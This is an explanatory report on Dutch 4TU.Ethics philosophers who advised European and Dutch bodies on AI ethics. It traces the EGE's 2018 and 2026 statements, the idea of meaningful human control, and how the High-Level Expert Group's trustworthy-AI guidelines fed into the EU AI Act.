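# 4TU.Ethics researchers on European and Dutch advisory bodies for AI

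## Who are the 4TU.Ethics researchers, and what can an ethics adviser do?

4TU.Ethics, in full the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, is a Dutch research centre whose members study the moral questions that new technology raises. They come from Delft University of Technology, Eindhoven University of Technology, the University of Twente, and Wageningen University & Research. Some of the centre's philosophers have sat on bodies that advise the Dutch government and the European Commission (the European Union's executive arm) on artificial intelligence (AI). These bodies write opinions, guidelines and reports, but they do not make law.

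4TU.Ethics started in 2007. The World Health Organization's biographical page *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven* names van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, as its founding scientific director, a post he held until 2013. The centre originally joined the philosophy departments of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente, and *Center for Ethics and Technology*, a page from Loyola University's Center for Digital Ethics & Policy, still lists it as 3TU.Ethics. 3TU became 4TU on 27 May 2016, when Wageningen University joined (4TU, *Wageningen University joins 3TU*, 2016). In 2019, researchers from Twente, Delft, Eindhoven and Utrecht won a Dutch research grant of 17.9 million euros for a ten-year programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. 4TU puts the centre's network at eighty active researchers.

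4TU.Ethics membership is loosely defined. 4TU's list includes people who now work elsewhere, such as Peter-Paul Verbeek, rector of the University of Amsterdam, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a professor in Vienna. It does not include Aimee van Wynsberghe, although Delft counts her seat on a European expert group among its ethics section's advisory roles. For someone who gave advice in 2018, their university at the time is therefore a better guide to membership than today's list.

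One of 4TU.Ethics's stated aims is to "help improve policy" by identifying the likely effects of new technologies and relating its findings to policy. It lists about ten committees on which its members have served. Most deal with older concerns: genetic modification, nuclear waste, health and environmental risk. Two deal with data, the Ethics Advisory Group of the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's privacy watchdog) and an expert group on big data and privacy at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, but none has AI in its title. The centre also calls itself "an important voice" in policy, but its list includes no names, dates or documents that would let a reader check this.

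### How advice enters government

A government that wants ethical advice on AI can ask a standing body, convene a group for one job, or pay for a study. The same people may do the work in each case, but the three arrangements differ in who picks them, who frames the question, and what the government owes them after they answer it.

The Commission's standing body is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE). In December 1997 it replaced a group of advisers on biotechnology that the Commission had set up in November 1991, and its remit covers all of science and technology. According to Frischhut (2021), the EGE had delivered 30 opinions by 2019. Philosophers make up only part of the group, as the fifteen people named in the European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017) came from the natural and social sciences,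 law and ethics.

The EGE's current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021). The Commission's President appoints up to 15 members from applicants to a public call, after a three-person committee has assessed the candidates. A term lasts at most three years, and nobody may serve more than three terms. Members sit in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest, so a Delft professor on the EGE does not represent Delft, the Netherlands or 4TU.Ethics.

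The Commission can put a question to the EGE and set its parameters and deadline. The EGE can also propose a question, but the responsible Commission department must agree before work starts. The group tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a simple majority decides, and members who disagree may attach a minority opinion under their own names. It is therefore risky to credit an EGE text to one member, because the group as a whole adopts it, even though a rapporteur may draft it.

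Once the group has adopted an opinion, the opinion must be sent to the Commission's President, the European Parliament and the Council (where the governments of the member states meet), and published without delay on the EGE's website. The decision does not oblige the Commission to follow a recommendation, to explain why it rejected one, or even to reply.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, van Wynsberghe's group, was a temporary body with a tighter brief. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, which had a deadline of 9 April 2018, gave the group until the summer of 2019 to produce ethics guidelines on AI and policy recommendations. The director-general of DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, appointed members for two years, and the group acted at DG CNECT's request. The call provided for up to 30 members, but the Commission appointed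 52 in June 2018.

The call for that group invited people to apply in a personal capacity, as the EGE's members do, but it also invited organisations, such as companies, trade unions and research centres, and representatives of an interest shared by several stakeholders. Only those in the personal category had to promise independence. A company's delegate could therefore represent the company, which matters for how one reads a text that the group adopted by consensus. According to a footnote in the call, the result "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up".

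For a commissioned study, a department chooses researchers rather than appointing members, agrees a question with them and receives a report. Its obligations to the researchers come from the contract, and it has no general duty to act on the findings. Studies often feed into the other two channels. The European Commission's decision on the EGE lets the responsible department start studies to collect scientific and technical information for the group, and the 2018 call included a similar promise to the High-Level Expert Group. An organisation called SAEGE now gathers knowledge and supplies ethical analysis for the EGE, which makes the recommendations itself.

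These rules may limit an adviser's independence. The Commission selects the EGE's members, runs its secretariat, agrees its work programme and decides who returns. When President Ursula von der Leyen reappointed the EGE's chair for three years in February 2025, the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics* presented this as recognition of Prainsack's work in the previous term. That may well be right, but the person who receives the opinions is also judging the people who write them. Money probably gives the Commission less influence. Members worked unpaid until the European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024) introduced 450 euros for a full day, for up to 40 days a year. An ordinary member can therefore earn at most 18,000 euros a year from the EGE, which is not enough to live on.

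The best protection is arguably the rule on publication. The Commission may ignore an opinion but cannot withhold it, so a member of the European Parliament can quote it against the Commission years later. Whether this amounts to influence is an open question. People sometimes say that ethics committees change little in practice, but Pykett et al. (2026), in *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems*, call that claim empirically untested. They interviewed 60 ethics advisers and civil servants in Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, which helps explain how advice works from the inside but doesn't directly cover Brussels or The Hague. A temporary body may also disappear while the problem remains, a risk that a standing body largely avoids. *Providing ethics advice in a pandemic, in theory and in practice* (2024) uses as its case study the "brief career" of the ethics board for the British health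 service's Covid-19 app.

### Who sat where

The roles below come from the WHO's biography of van den Hoven and from *Maatschappelijke Impact & Publieke Bijdragen*, TU Delft's page on the public work of its ethics and philosophy section. That page covers only Delft staff, so it leaves out colleagues at Twente, Eindhoven and Wageningen.

| Person | University at the time | Body | Years | Task or text |
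|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeroen van den Hoven | Delft | EGE | No years in either source | Opinions and statements, some of them on AI |
| Aimee van Wynsberghe | Delft | High-Level Expert Group | Group appointed June 2018 | AI ethics guidelines; policy recommendations |
| Sabine Roeser | Delft | Working group on ethics and digitisation at ECP, a Dutch platform of public and private parties | From 2018 | Ethics of digitisation; no text listed |
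| Jeroen van den Hoven | Delft | Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | Appointed 2024 | Military uses of AI; no text listed |

Both TU Delft and the WHO describe van den Hoven as a "permanent member" of the EGE. The 2021 rules limit members to three terms of three years, so "permanent" presumably distinguishes full members from the outside experts whom the Commission may invite to single meetings.

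Some of these advisers, such as Roeser, came to AI after advising on other technologies. Before joining the working group on digitisation, Roeser served on a subcommittee on the ethics of genetic modification (2009–2017) and on the advisory board of a research programme on nuclear waste (2011–2018). A philosopher of risk can apply much of what they learn from one such subject to the next, for instance about how to treat uncertainty or who bears a danger that others profit from.

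### From a value to a requirement

Van den Hoven and several colleagues also brought a method called design for values, which turns moral values into requirements that engineers can build and test. It starts from the observation that values enter a technology early, while people are still deciding what it will do, and that criticism after the launch often comes too late to change much. 4TU.Ethics writes that it is "relatively easy to embark on unfettered technological development" and much harder to work considered moral values into research, design and production.

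Suppose a railway company wants to count passengers with cameras and image-recognition software, so that it can send longer trains when platforms fill up. One value at stake is privacy, but that word alone is too abstract for an engineer to work with. The designers therefore ask what privacy requires in this setting. One answer is the norm that the system should collect no more data than it needs to count passengers. From this norm they derive the technical requirement that the camera convert each image into a number on the device itself, erase the image within one second, and send out only the number. An inspector can check whether the camera complies by recording everything it transmits for a day and searching its memory for stored pictures.

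The chain is just as useful in the other direction. The one-second limit exists because of the norm, and the norm exists to protect privacy. If the police want thirty days of footage after an assault on a platform, privacy conflicts with safety, and the company can see exactly where they conflict, which is over whether to keep footage for one second or thirty days and whether it shows faces. The company may find a design that eases the conflict, such as an alarm button that starts a recording.

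The method is weakest at the step from value to norm. Someone could hold that privacy requires passengers' consent to any camera, and by that norm the same device fails however fast it erases its pictures. Inspection cannot settle which norm is right. A system can also meet its requirement and still harm the value behind it. If only one villager ever takes the last train, the company can infer from a count of one at midnight who came home. People who use the method still need moral argument, but they must have it at a definite step and write down the result.

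Norms appeal to people who write guidelines because they are more specific than values but less detailed than technical specifications. Under the 2018 call, the High-Level Expert Group was to cover values such as fairness, safety, transparency, privacy and dignity. Almost nobody opposes these, but a text that only listed them would give a software company nothing to do and a regulator nothing to check. Nor can a committee write technical specifications for every hospital, bank and railway. It can agree on norms and leave the specifications to engineers or standards bodies. Norms also help groups that work by consensus. A lawyer, a trade unionist and a philosopher may agree that a system should collect no more data than it needs while disagreeing completely about why privacy matters. However, such agreement can hide a dispute that returns as soon as somebody has to set an exact figure, such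 as a number of seconds.

### What advisers say good advice is

In November 2026, three people with long experience of advising governments discussed that work in a public webinar. They were Behnam Taebi, professor of energy and climate ethics at Delft; Nils-Eric Sahlin of Lund University, vice-chair of the EGE; and Margit Sutrop, a philosopher at the University of Tartu and member of the Estonian parliament. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact*, the organisers' summary, reports that the speakers agreed that the most important step is often to identify and clarify the ethical question.

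Sahlin recommended a "humble Socratic approach", in which the adviser starts by asking policymakers exactly what they need, stays in conversation with them, and is open about gaps in the evidence. He added that policy advice always contains values, so the adviser should state them. Sutrop described the aim as helping decision-makers recognise and critically reflect on the values and assumptions in their own decisions.

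If a minister asks whether the station cameras are ethical, an adviser cannot answer well without knowing what the cameras are for. Counting passengers only requires a number, but finding a missing child requires images of faces and perhaps a search across many stations. An adviser who gives a verdict before asking about the purpose assumes one, and so ranks privacy and safety without telling the minister.

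There is also a democratic reason for this restraint. In *A roadmap for ethics advice for public policy*, Brom presents ethics advice as a support for public reasoning in a democracy and rejects the idea that it could replace that reasoning. The EGE's members are unelected, and if they gave only their conclusions, a parliament could only obey or ignore them. Stating the values behind those conclusions gives politicians an argument they can dispute.

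Still, advisers cannot only ask questions. The EGE's rules require every opinion to include recommendations, and an official drafting a law will eventually want to know what the group thinks. For example, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026, the EGE and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. They ask for stronger testing and human oversight wherever a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

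## What has the EGE said about AI, and what was van den Hoven's part?

The EGE adopted its main statement on the ethics of AI, drafted by Jeroen van den Hoven, on 9 March 2018. The European Commission's *Experts call for placing ecological sustainability at the core of EU policies* (2026) dates the group to 1991, under President Jacques Delors, by counting the biotechnology advisers who preceded it. The group's early work, before it took up AI, was mostly on biomedical ethics.

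Van den Hoven was one of the fifteen members the Commission appointed in 2017. The Commission reappointed him in early 2022, when 150 people applied for fifteen places. In TU Delft's *Jeroen van den Hoven reappointed in European Group on Ethics* (2022), he predicted new laws on big data, AI and the power of Big Tech, and expected the Commission to ask the EGE about the ethical issues. He was still a member in June 2026, when the Delft Design for Values Institute's *New EGE Opinion on Valuing Nature* described his work with other members on an opinion about nature. If his first term began in 2017, his current term is his third and the last the rules allow.

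By 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) had shrunk to 11 members. They are probably the eleven academics who wrote *The Green Transition will be just* (Prainsack, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2026) with a Commission official. All eleven are on the EGE's own list of members for 2022–2025, but only Prainsack, Sahlin and van den Hoven had also adopted the 2018 statement. Any changes in the EGE's advice on AI between 2018 and 2026 may therefore be due as much to new members as to changed opinions.

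### The statement of March 2018

TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls van den Hoven the "sole rapporteur" of the EGE's twenty-page *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). Van den Hoven drafted the text with help from Commission staff, and all fifteen members adopted it, so its positions are the group's.

The EGE complained that too many people were writing AI ethics separately. It mentioned the engineers' association IEEE, companies such as IBM and Microsoft, a draft declaration from Montreal, and the 23 Asilomar principles, whose hundreds of signatories were mostly scientists, AI researchers and people from industry. Some countries had already passed laws on self-driving cars, while others had done nothing. The EGE called all this "a patchwork of disparate initiatives" and warned that companies might go "ethics shopping", moving their AI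 work to regions with lower standards, and that a few regions, disciplines or industries might dominate the debate. It wanted a framework with international recognition, presumably because a purely European one would not stop a company from leaving Europe.

The EGE put "autonomous" in quotation marks in the title because it considered the word "somewhat of a misnomer" for machines that operate with little human help, such as self-driving cars. In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to set their own rules and choose their own goals. The EGE held that this typically involves self-awareness and the ability to direct one's life according to reasons and values, and that only human beings have it. It concluded that machines cannot have the moral standing or dignity of a person, and that nobody should manage human beings as if they were objects or data, even where the technology would allow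 it.

The weak point in the EGE's argument is its claim that only humans can be autonomous. The EGE applied this claim to every artefact, "however advanced and sophisticated", but gave no reason why a future system could never have the features it listed. Its practical conclusions do not depend on the claim. A person with no view on machine consciousness can still think that a benefits office should not let unsupervised software cut off a family's income.

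The EGE then argued that moral responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It used "responsibility" broadly, to cover causing something, having to explain it, paying for the damage, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a role. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank can't just blame the algorithm; it still has to explain the refusal and correct it. The argument is persuasive for explanation, payment and blame, but odd for causation, since the software may well have caused the refusal. The EGE probably meant only that a machine's causal role does not excuse the people behind it.

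The EGE saw that holding humans responsible leaves open which human is responsible, and it asked whether people would become moral "crumple zones", placed in a system "just to absorb liability". It also thought that public debate about self-driving cars focused too much on trolley problems, in which a car must choose whom to kill. It wanted people to ask which earlier design decisions had led to that choice, which values should inform a design, and who should weigh those values when they conflict. These are the questions of design for values, so the rapporteur's own research is easy to recognise here.

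### The nine principles

The EGE based its principles on the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the member states had already accepted.

| Principle | What the EGE asked for |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Limits on how algorithms classify people, especially without their knowledge; legal limits on making people believe that a machine is a human being |
| Autonomy | People choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a system, and understand it well enough to intervene or stop it |
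| Responsibility | Systems serve a social and environmental good that democratic deliberation has defined; developers take precautions against misuse |
| Justice, equity and solidarity | Equal access to AI and fair sharing of its benefits; early detection and removal of discriminatory bias in data |
| Democracy | Public debate settles the key decisions on regulation; AI does not subvert political choice or the variety of ways to live |
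| Rule of law and accountability | Access to justice and redress; governments make clear who is liable for damage |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Strict tests before release, covering safety for users and surroundings, resistance to hacking, and emotional safety; special care for vulnerable people |
| Data protection and privacy | No use of personal data without informed consent; freedom from surveillance |
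| Sustainability | Priority for protecting the environment, including for future generations |

Some of these demand much more than others. A company can tell whether its chatbot admits to being a machine, but it would struggle to show that its product serves the global good. Under privacy, the EGE suggested only that "consideration may be given" to a debate about two new rights, one to meaningful human contact and one not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The second right would rule out much online advertising.

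The EGE meant the principles as a first step. It urged the Commission to launch and support a wide public deliberation that would connect the scattered initiatives and include people with different expertise and values. This deliberation should produce a common ethical and legal framework for designing, producing, using and governing AI. The EGE also asked the Commission to find out which existing laws could deal with the problems and whether Europe needed new ones. It was therefore considering binding law from the start, although it did not propose a particular law.

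Three days after the statement, TU Delft, the rapporteur's employer, called it the "cornerstone" of the AI ethics guidelines that the Commission was planning. This was a forecast, made before the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group that would write those guidelines.

### What is meaningful human control?

The EGE took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and credited it to the campaign group Article 36. It saw broad agreement that such control over weapons and vehicles is essential to moral responsibility. It briefly explained the phrase as meaning that people, rather than machines or software, should "ultimately remain in control" and should therefore carry the moral responsibility. It added that people now needed to work out what the phrase means and how to put such control in place.

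Van den Hoven was already working on that with Filippo Santoni de Sio, a fellow philosopher at Delft. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, people control what they do when their actions come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from a person's mind to a system of people and machines, and set two conditions for such control.

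One condition, which they called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those reasons or facts change, its behaviour should change too.

The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

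A car might steer and brake by itself on the motorway but require the driver to take over when it meets something it can't handle. When it approaches roadworks where people are working a metre from the traffic, any decent driver has a reason to slow down. If the car detects only other vehicles and keeps to 100 kilometres an hour, it fails the tracking condition, even if the driver's hands are on the wheel. A better sensor might fix this, or the manufacturer could prevent the system from switching on near roadworks.

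Suppose the car does sound an alarm, but only two seconds before it reaches the workers. The driver accepts responsibility but has had no training and thought that the car could manage roadworks. The engineers know that two seconds is too short, but they have assumed that the driver is responsible for whatever happens after the alarm. Nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition, which are understanding the system and accepting responsibility for it. If the car hits someone, a court may still blame the driver, who then becomes the crumple zone that the EGE was worried about.

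The paper makes meaningful control harder to achieve than the EGE's short explanation suggests, because a person with a steering wheel or a stop button may still lack it. The paper is more permissive in another way. The EGE's principle of autonomy called for users to be able to intervene in a system or terminate it. An emergency brake that acts in a fifth of a second gives the driver no time to do either, but it could still satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven if it brakes for the right reasons and somebody at the manufacturer understands it and takes responsibility for it. Their account seems more useful for fast systems, since requiring that a human always be able to step in would ban some devices that save lives.

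The tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons but doesn't specify whose reasons count, which is a difficult question. The driver wants to get home, the road workers want traffic to move very slowly, and the manufacturer wants a car that customers enjoy. A system can't follow all of these reasons at once.

### Are the principles too abstract?

The EGE's nine principles have much the same problem. Critics often object that such lists don't settle conflicts between values or tell engineers what to build.

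If an employer uses software to sort job applications, then under the principle of justice, someone should check whether it discriminates. An auditor checking whether it rejects more applicants from one ethnic group needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. But under the principle of privacy, nobody should run a system on personal data without informed consent, and many applicants will not want to give an employer this information. The EGE did not rank the two principles. It asked how designers should weigh conflicting values, and who should do it, but left these questions open.

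A defender of design for values would reply that principles are only a starting point. The designers could turn privacy into the norm that the employer never sees anyone's ethnicity, and then into requirements that only an outside auditor collects the data, takes it only from volunteers, and deletes it after the test. They could turn justice into a maximum gap between the groups' rejection rates. This would give the engineers something to build and remove most of the conflict.

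Some of the conflict remains, however. If only nine people from a small minority volunteer, the auditor can't tell discrimination from chance, and somebody must decide whether to collect more data without consent or accept that discrimination against this group may go unnoticed. So the reply works well against the complaint that principles give engineers no guidance, but less well against the complaint about conflicts, because design can reduce a conflict but can't always remove it. For the conflicts that remain, the EGE's answer in 2018 was public deliberation, which is slow and may itself end in disagreement.

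### From values to infrastructure

In 2021 the EGE issued *Values for the future*, a statement on the role of ethics in European and global governance, and sent it to President von der Leyen. Van den Hoven was again rapporteur, according to TU Delft's *New EGE statement on ethics and governance for responsible future making*. The group suggested that only a "profoundly inclusive deliberation on values" could secure a shared, egalitarian and sustainable future. This is recognisably its 2018 idea about deliberation, applied well beyond AI.

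The Ethics Advice Mechanism published the two AI statements of autumn 2026 in the name of the advisory groups rather than a drafter, so they are best treated as the collective work of those groups, including the EGE, of which van den Hoven was one member.

The EGE issued the earlier one on 8 September 2026. It deals with neuro-AI, meaning systems that combine AI with technology for monitoring, interpreting or influencing brain activity. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the EGE wrote about the infrastructure through which companies and others collect and reuse brain data: the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices. It chose not to repeat existing work on privacy and mental integrity.

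The reason for this shift is that protecting each person's data separately may not be enough. Someone who wears a headband to help them concentrate might agree to let its maker store their brain readings. The maker could combine these with readings from a million other customers, train a model that infers moods, and use it to adjust what each customer sees. It could then measure how each customer's brain responds and adjust again. Each customer consented to storage, but no one customer's consent covers what the model can do to all of them. The EGE acknowledged that many such capabilities are still unevenly developed, and said regulation should be proportionate to both what exists now and what may plausibly come.

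The Austrian web portal era.gv.at lists the EGE's recommendations in *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). The EGE wants EU data protection law to define and protect brain data, including anything inferred from it. It also wants responsible development of "brain foundation models", protection for individuals when others use such data in decisions that matter to them, public capacity to govern the infrastructure, and a targeted check of whether current EU rules are adequate. In 2018, by contrast, the EGE had only mentioned a possible right not to be measured or analysed.

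On 16 November 2026 the EGE and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued their joint statement on the next phase of AI. According to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the small American nonprofit DG Humana, the Commission's news page called such cooperation unusual. In 2018 the EGE had asked whether Europe needed new law. Now that the AI Act existed, the advisers asked the EU to enforce it and not to weaken it under outside pressure. But they thought that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice", and three of their proposals go beyond the 2018 statement.

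In 2018 the EGE observed that AI was advancing faster than anyone could answer the questions it raised, and called for a faster and better organised debate. In 2026 the advisers wanted the speed of the technology itself to depend on its risks. Lower-risk applications could move quickly, while extra testing would often delay riskier ones.

According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the advisers also want Europe to have its own expertise and testing facilities, independent of the companies and non-European actors that develop AI. In 2018 the EGE had noted that the most advanced capabilities were accumulating in private hands and had called for strict tests before release, but it had not said who should check the developers' results. The advisers now also want continuous monitoring after release, with reports of incidents and near misses. Independent testing is probably the most important addition,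 because a regulator that can't run its own tests has to rely on the company's. But independence from companies and independence from other countries are separate aims, since a European developer has as much reason as an American one to present its own model favourably.

The third addition is the category of deployments that are difficult to reverse. In 2018 the EGE had wanted users to be able to stop a system, but that is not always enough. If a benefits agency hands its decisions to software and dismisses its caseworkers, it can still switch the software off, but then nobody is left to do the work. The new category covers this kind of dependence and gives officials a reason to examine a system closely before they adopt it, even when each decision seems minor. Officials will still need a test for what counts as difficult to reverse, since almost any organisation can rehire people if it has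 enough money and time.

The advisers also dropped the quotation marks used around "autonomous" in 2018, writing of "highly autonomous" deployments and "operationally autonomous" systems. The word "operationally" keeps part of the old distinction, because it describes how a system runs without implying that it governs itself in the moral sense.

The joint statement can still be criticized as too abstract. DG Humana objected that a promise to protect "human agency" leaves open whose agency it is, and illustrated this with an imaginary housing office clerk who oversees software that ranks applicants. The clerk has forty minutes to check two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. The clerk may move any name but cannot see what the ranking left out or how the software arrived at the one-line reason beside each name.

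Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions identify the problem more precisely than a general call for human oversight does. The clerk doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for it, so unless somebody else does, the arrangement fails the tracing condition. If the ranking ignores a fact that should matter, such as an applicant's disability, the arrangement also fails the tracking condition. The office could fix both faults and still give applicants no way to object, so they also need the redress that the EGE included under the rule of law in 2018.

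## What did van Wynsberghe's expert group produce, and did it reach the AI Act?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, on which Aimee van Wynsberghe was a rapporteur, produced four documents between 2018 and 2020. The AI Act's recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain the law, name the first document, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and list its seven requirements. Several binding articles resemble the guidelines but do not cite them.

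The group's 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society. Two of them, Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe, worked at Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). Dignum is a computer scientist, while van Wynsberghe came from robot ethics. According to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* (2023), she wrote a doctoral thesis on care robots at Twente in 2012, worked there until 2017 and then moved to Delft. Since 2021 she has held a chair in the applied ethics of AI at Bonn.

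The thesis proposed an ethical framework for designing and deploying care robots. If a hospital wants a robot that lifts patients out of bed, an engineer can easily test whether it drops anyone. But a nurse who lifts a patient by hand may also feel the patient stiffen with pain, and the engineer won't think to build in a substitute for that unless somebody first describes what good lifting involves. Like the thesis, the group's guidelines turn values into things a developer can check. But design for values generally works this way, so the similarity doesn't show that van Wynsberghe wrote any particular passage.

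Van Wynsberghe's CV lists her as rapporteur from 2018 to 2020 without naming the document. The group divided the work among several rapporteurs. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, was co-rapporteur for the assessment list, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She also shared the drafting of the policy recommendations with Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, as the journalists Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines*. Van Wynsberghe was therefore probably responsible for one part of the work, and her title is not grounds for crediting her with the guidelines as a whole.

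### From a principle to a checklist

The group spent nine months on the guidelines, its coordinator Nathalie Smuha (2019) wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The group dealt mostly with ethics and robustness rather than the law.

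The group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions. It derived seven requirements from these principles, and then a list of questions for developers and users from the requirements.

Respect for human autonomy is too abstract to test in software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The matching requirement, human agency and oversight, is more specific. People must understand the system well enough to make their own informed decisions, and somebody must be able to supervise it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the group's demand that such systems "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice".

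The guidelines describe three forms of supervision. With a "human in the loop", a nurse would confirm each warning before anything happened. With a "human on the loop", people would intervene while designing the system and then monitor it. A "human in command" would decide whether and when the hospital should use the software. The group didn't insist on the first form, because a person often can't, and sometimes shouldn't, intervene in every decision.

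The assessment list turns this into questions a hospital can answer. Have the supervisors been trained to supervise? Is there a stop button or another procedure for safely ending an operation? Has anyone taken steps to keep users from relying too much on the system?

These questions are useful, but a hospital could answer yes to all three and still have poor oversight. If 36 of the 40 warnings in a shift are false, nurses may start to dismiss them all without looking, including the four that are real. The list deals with staff trusting the system too much, so it doesn't address this problem. It is also a self-assessment, so nobody outside the hospital has to check the answers.

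The group's second document, from June 2019, contains 33 policy and investment recommendations, which the European Commission describes as aimed at sustainability, growth, competitiveness and inclusion. The group wanted regulation to be stricter where the risk was higher, which later became the organising idea of the AI Act. It also called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. In July 2020 the group finished with a revised assessment list and a paper on applying its recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

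### What came from the EGE?

In the guidelines, the group wrote that it was building on the EGE's nine principles of 2018. TU Delft was therefore partly right when it predicted that van den Hoven's text would be the cornerstone of the guidelines.

The contents changed considerably, however. Privacy and sustainability moved down from principles to requirements, and democracy and solidarity were no longer principles. The new list looks more like the long-standing principles of medical ethics, which are to respect autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* was even closer to them, because it still included a principle of doing good. Another team, led by Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher in the group, had proposed the same five principles as the draft shortly before.

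One of the EGE's demands in 2018 was for legal limits on making people believe that a machine is a human being. The 2019 guidelines included a similar norm, that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. The AI Act requires companies to design their chatbots to tell people this, unless it is obvious. But the Act doesn't credit the EGE, and many others had asked for the same thing by 2024.

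### What reached the AI Act?

The guidelines reached the people who made the law. The European Commission says its 2020 White Paper on AI, which prepared for legislation, drew on the group's work, and the European Parliament (2020) cited the guidelines in a report. Recital 27 of the final Act refers to the guidelines and sets out all seven requirements as non-binding principles. An article on voluntary codes of conduct also mentions the EU's ethical guidelines as possible material for such codes.

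In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote the White Paper.

Among the Act's binding rules, most of the requirements have a counterpart but no citation:

| Requirement of 2019 | Closest binding rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight of high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 26) |
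| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training data (Article 10); older data protection law covers most of privacy |
| Transparency | Automatic records (Article 12); instructions for use (Article 13); disclosure to people who meet a chatbot (Article 50) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10), but no general duty to be fair |
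| Societal and environmental well-being | Little; makers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17); assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) |

The rules on human oversight are the strongest evidence that the group influenced the Act. Pinsent Masons concluded that the Commission's draft law carried the idea over from the group, and quoted the draft's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The final Act goes further than the checklist by giving different people different duties. Under Article 14, the company that makes the sepsis software must design it so that a nurse can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign the supervision to someone with the training and authority to do it. These duties come closer than the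 checklist to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, under which somebody must understand a system and answer for it, although neither article uses their phrase "meaningful human control". The duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whereas the group's guidelines were meant for all AI.

The AI Act also changed the group's proposal that developers examine a system's effects on fundamental rights before they build it. Under Article 27, only some organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, must do this, and only before first use. By then the design is finished, so it is hard to improve a bad system, though the assessment can still stop its use. In November 2026 the European Commission was still collecting comments on a questionnaire to help these organisations with the assessment.

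Of the seven requirements in the group's guidelines, well-being lost the most on the way to the AI Act. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) describes a footnote in which the Commission called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". Energy use, at least, is not vague, since a company can measure it in kilowatt-hours. EUobserver concluded that the Commission had left out two of the seven requirements, but the guidelines count environmental and social well-being as one, so the footnote accounts for only one omission. The subject has since become van Wynsberghe's main field. According to Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Aimee van Wynsberghe*, she studies both the use of AI for sustainability and the often hidden environmental harm of AI itself.

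While still at Delft, van Wynsberghe also wrote a study for STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, on translating the group's principles into design requirements and policy (STOA, 2020). Its main proposal, summarised in STOA's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), is that organisations should log their ethical decisions before they deploy a system. For instance, a city that uses software to assign children to schools would record who decided that living nearby should count for more than having a sister at the school, and why. A parent could then challenge that decision rather than an unexplained score. The AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices and the reasons for them, but it doesn't mention the study.

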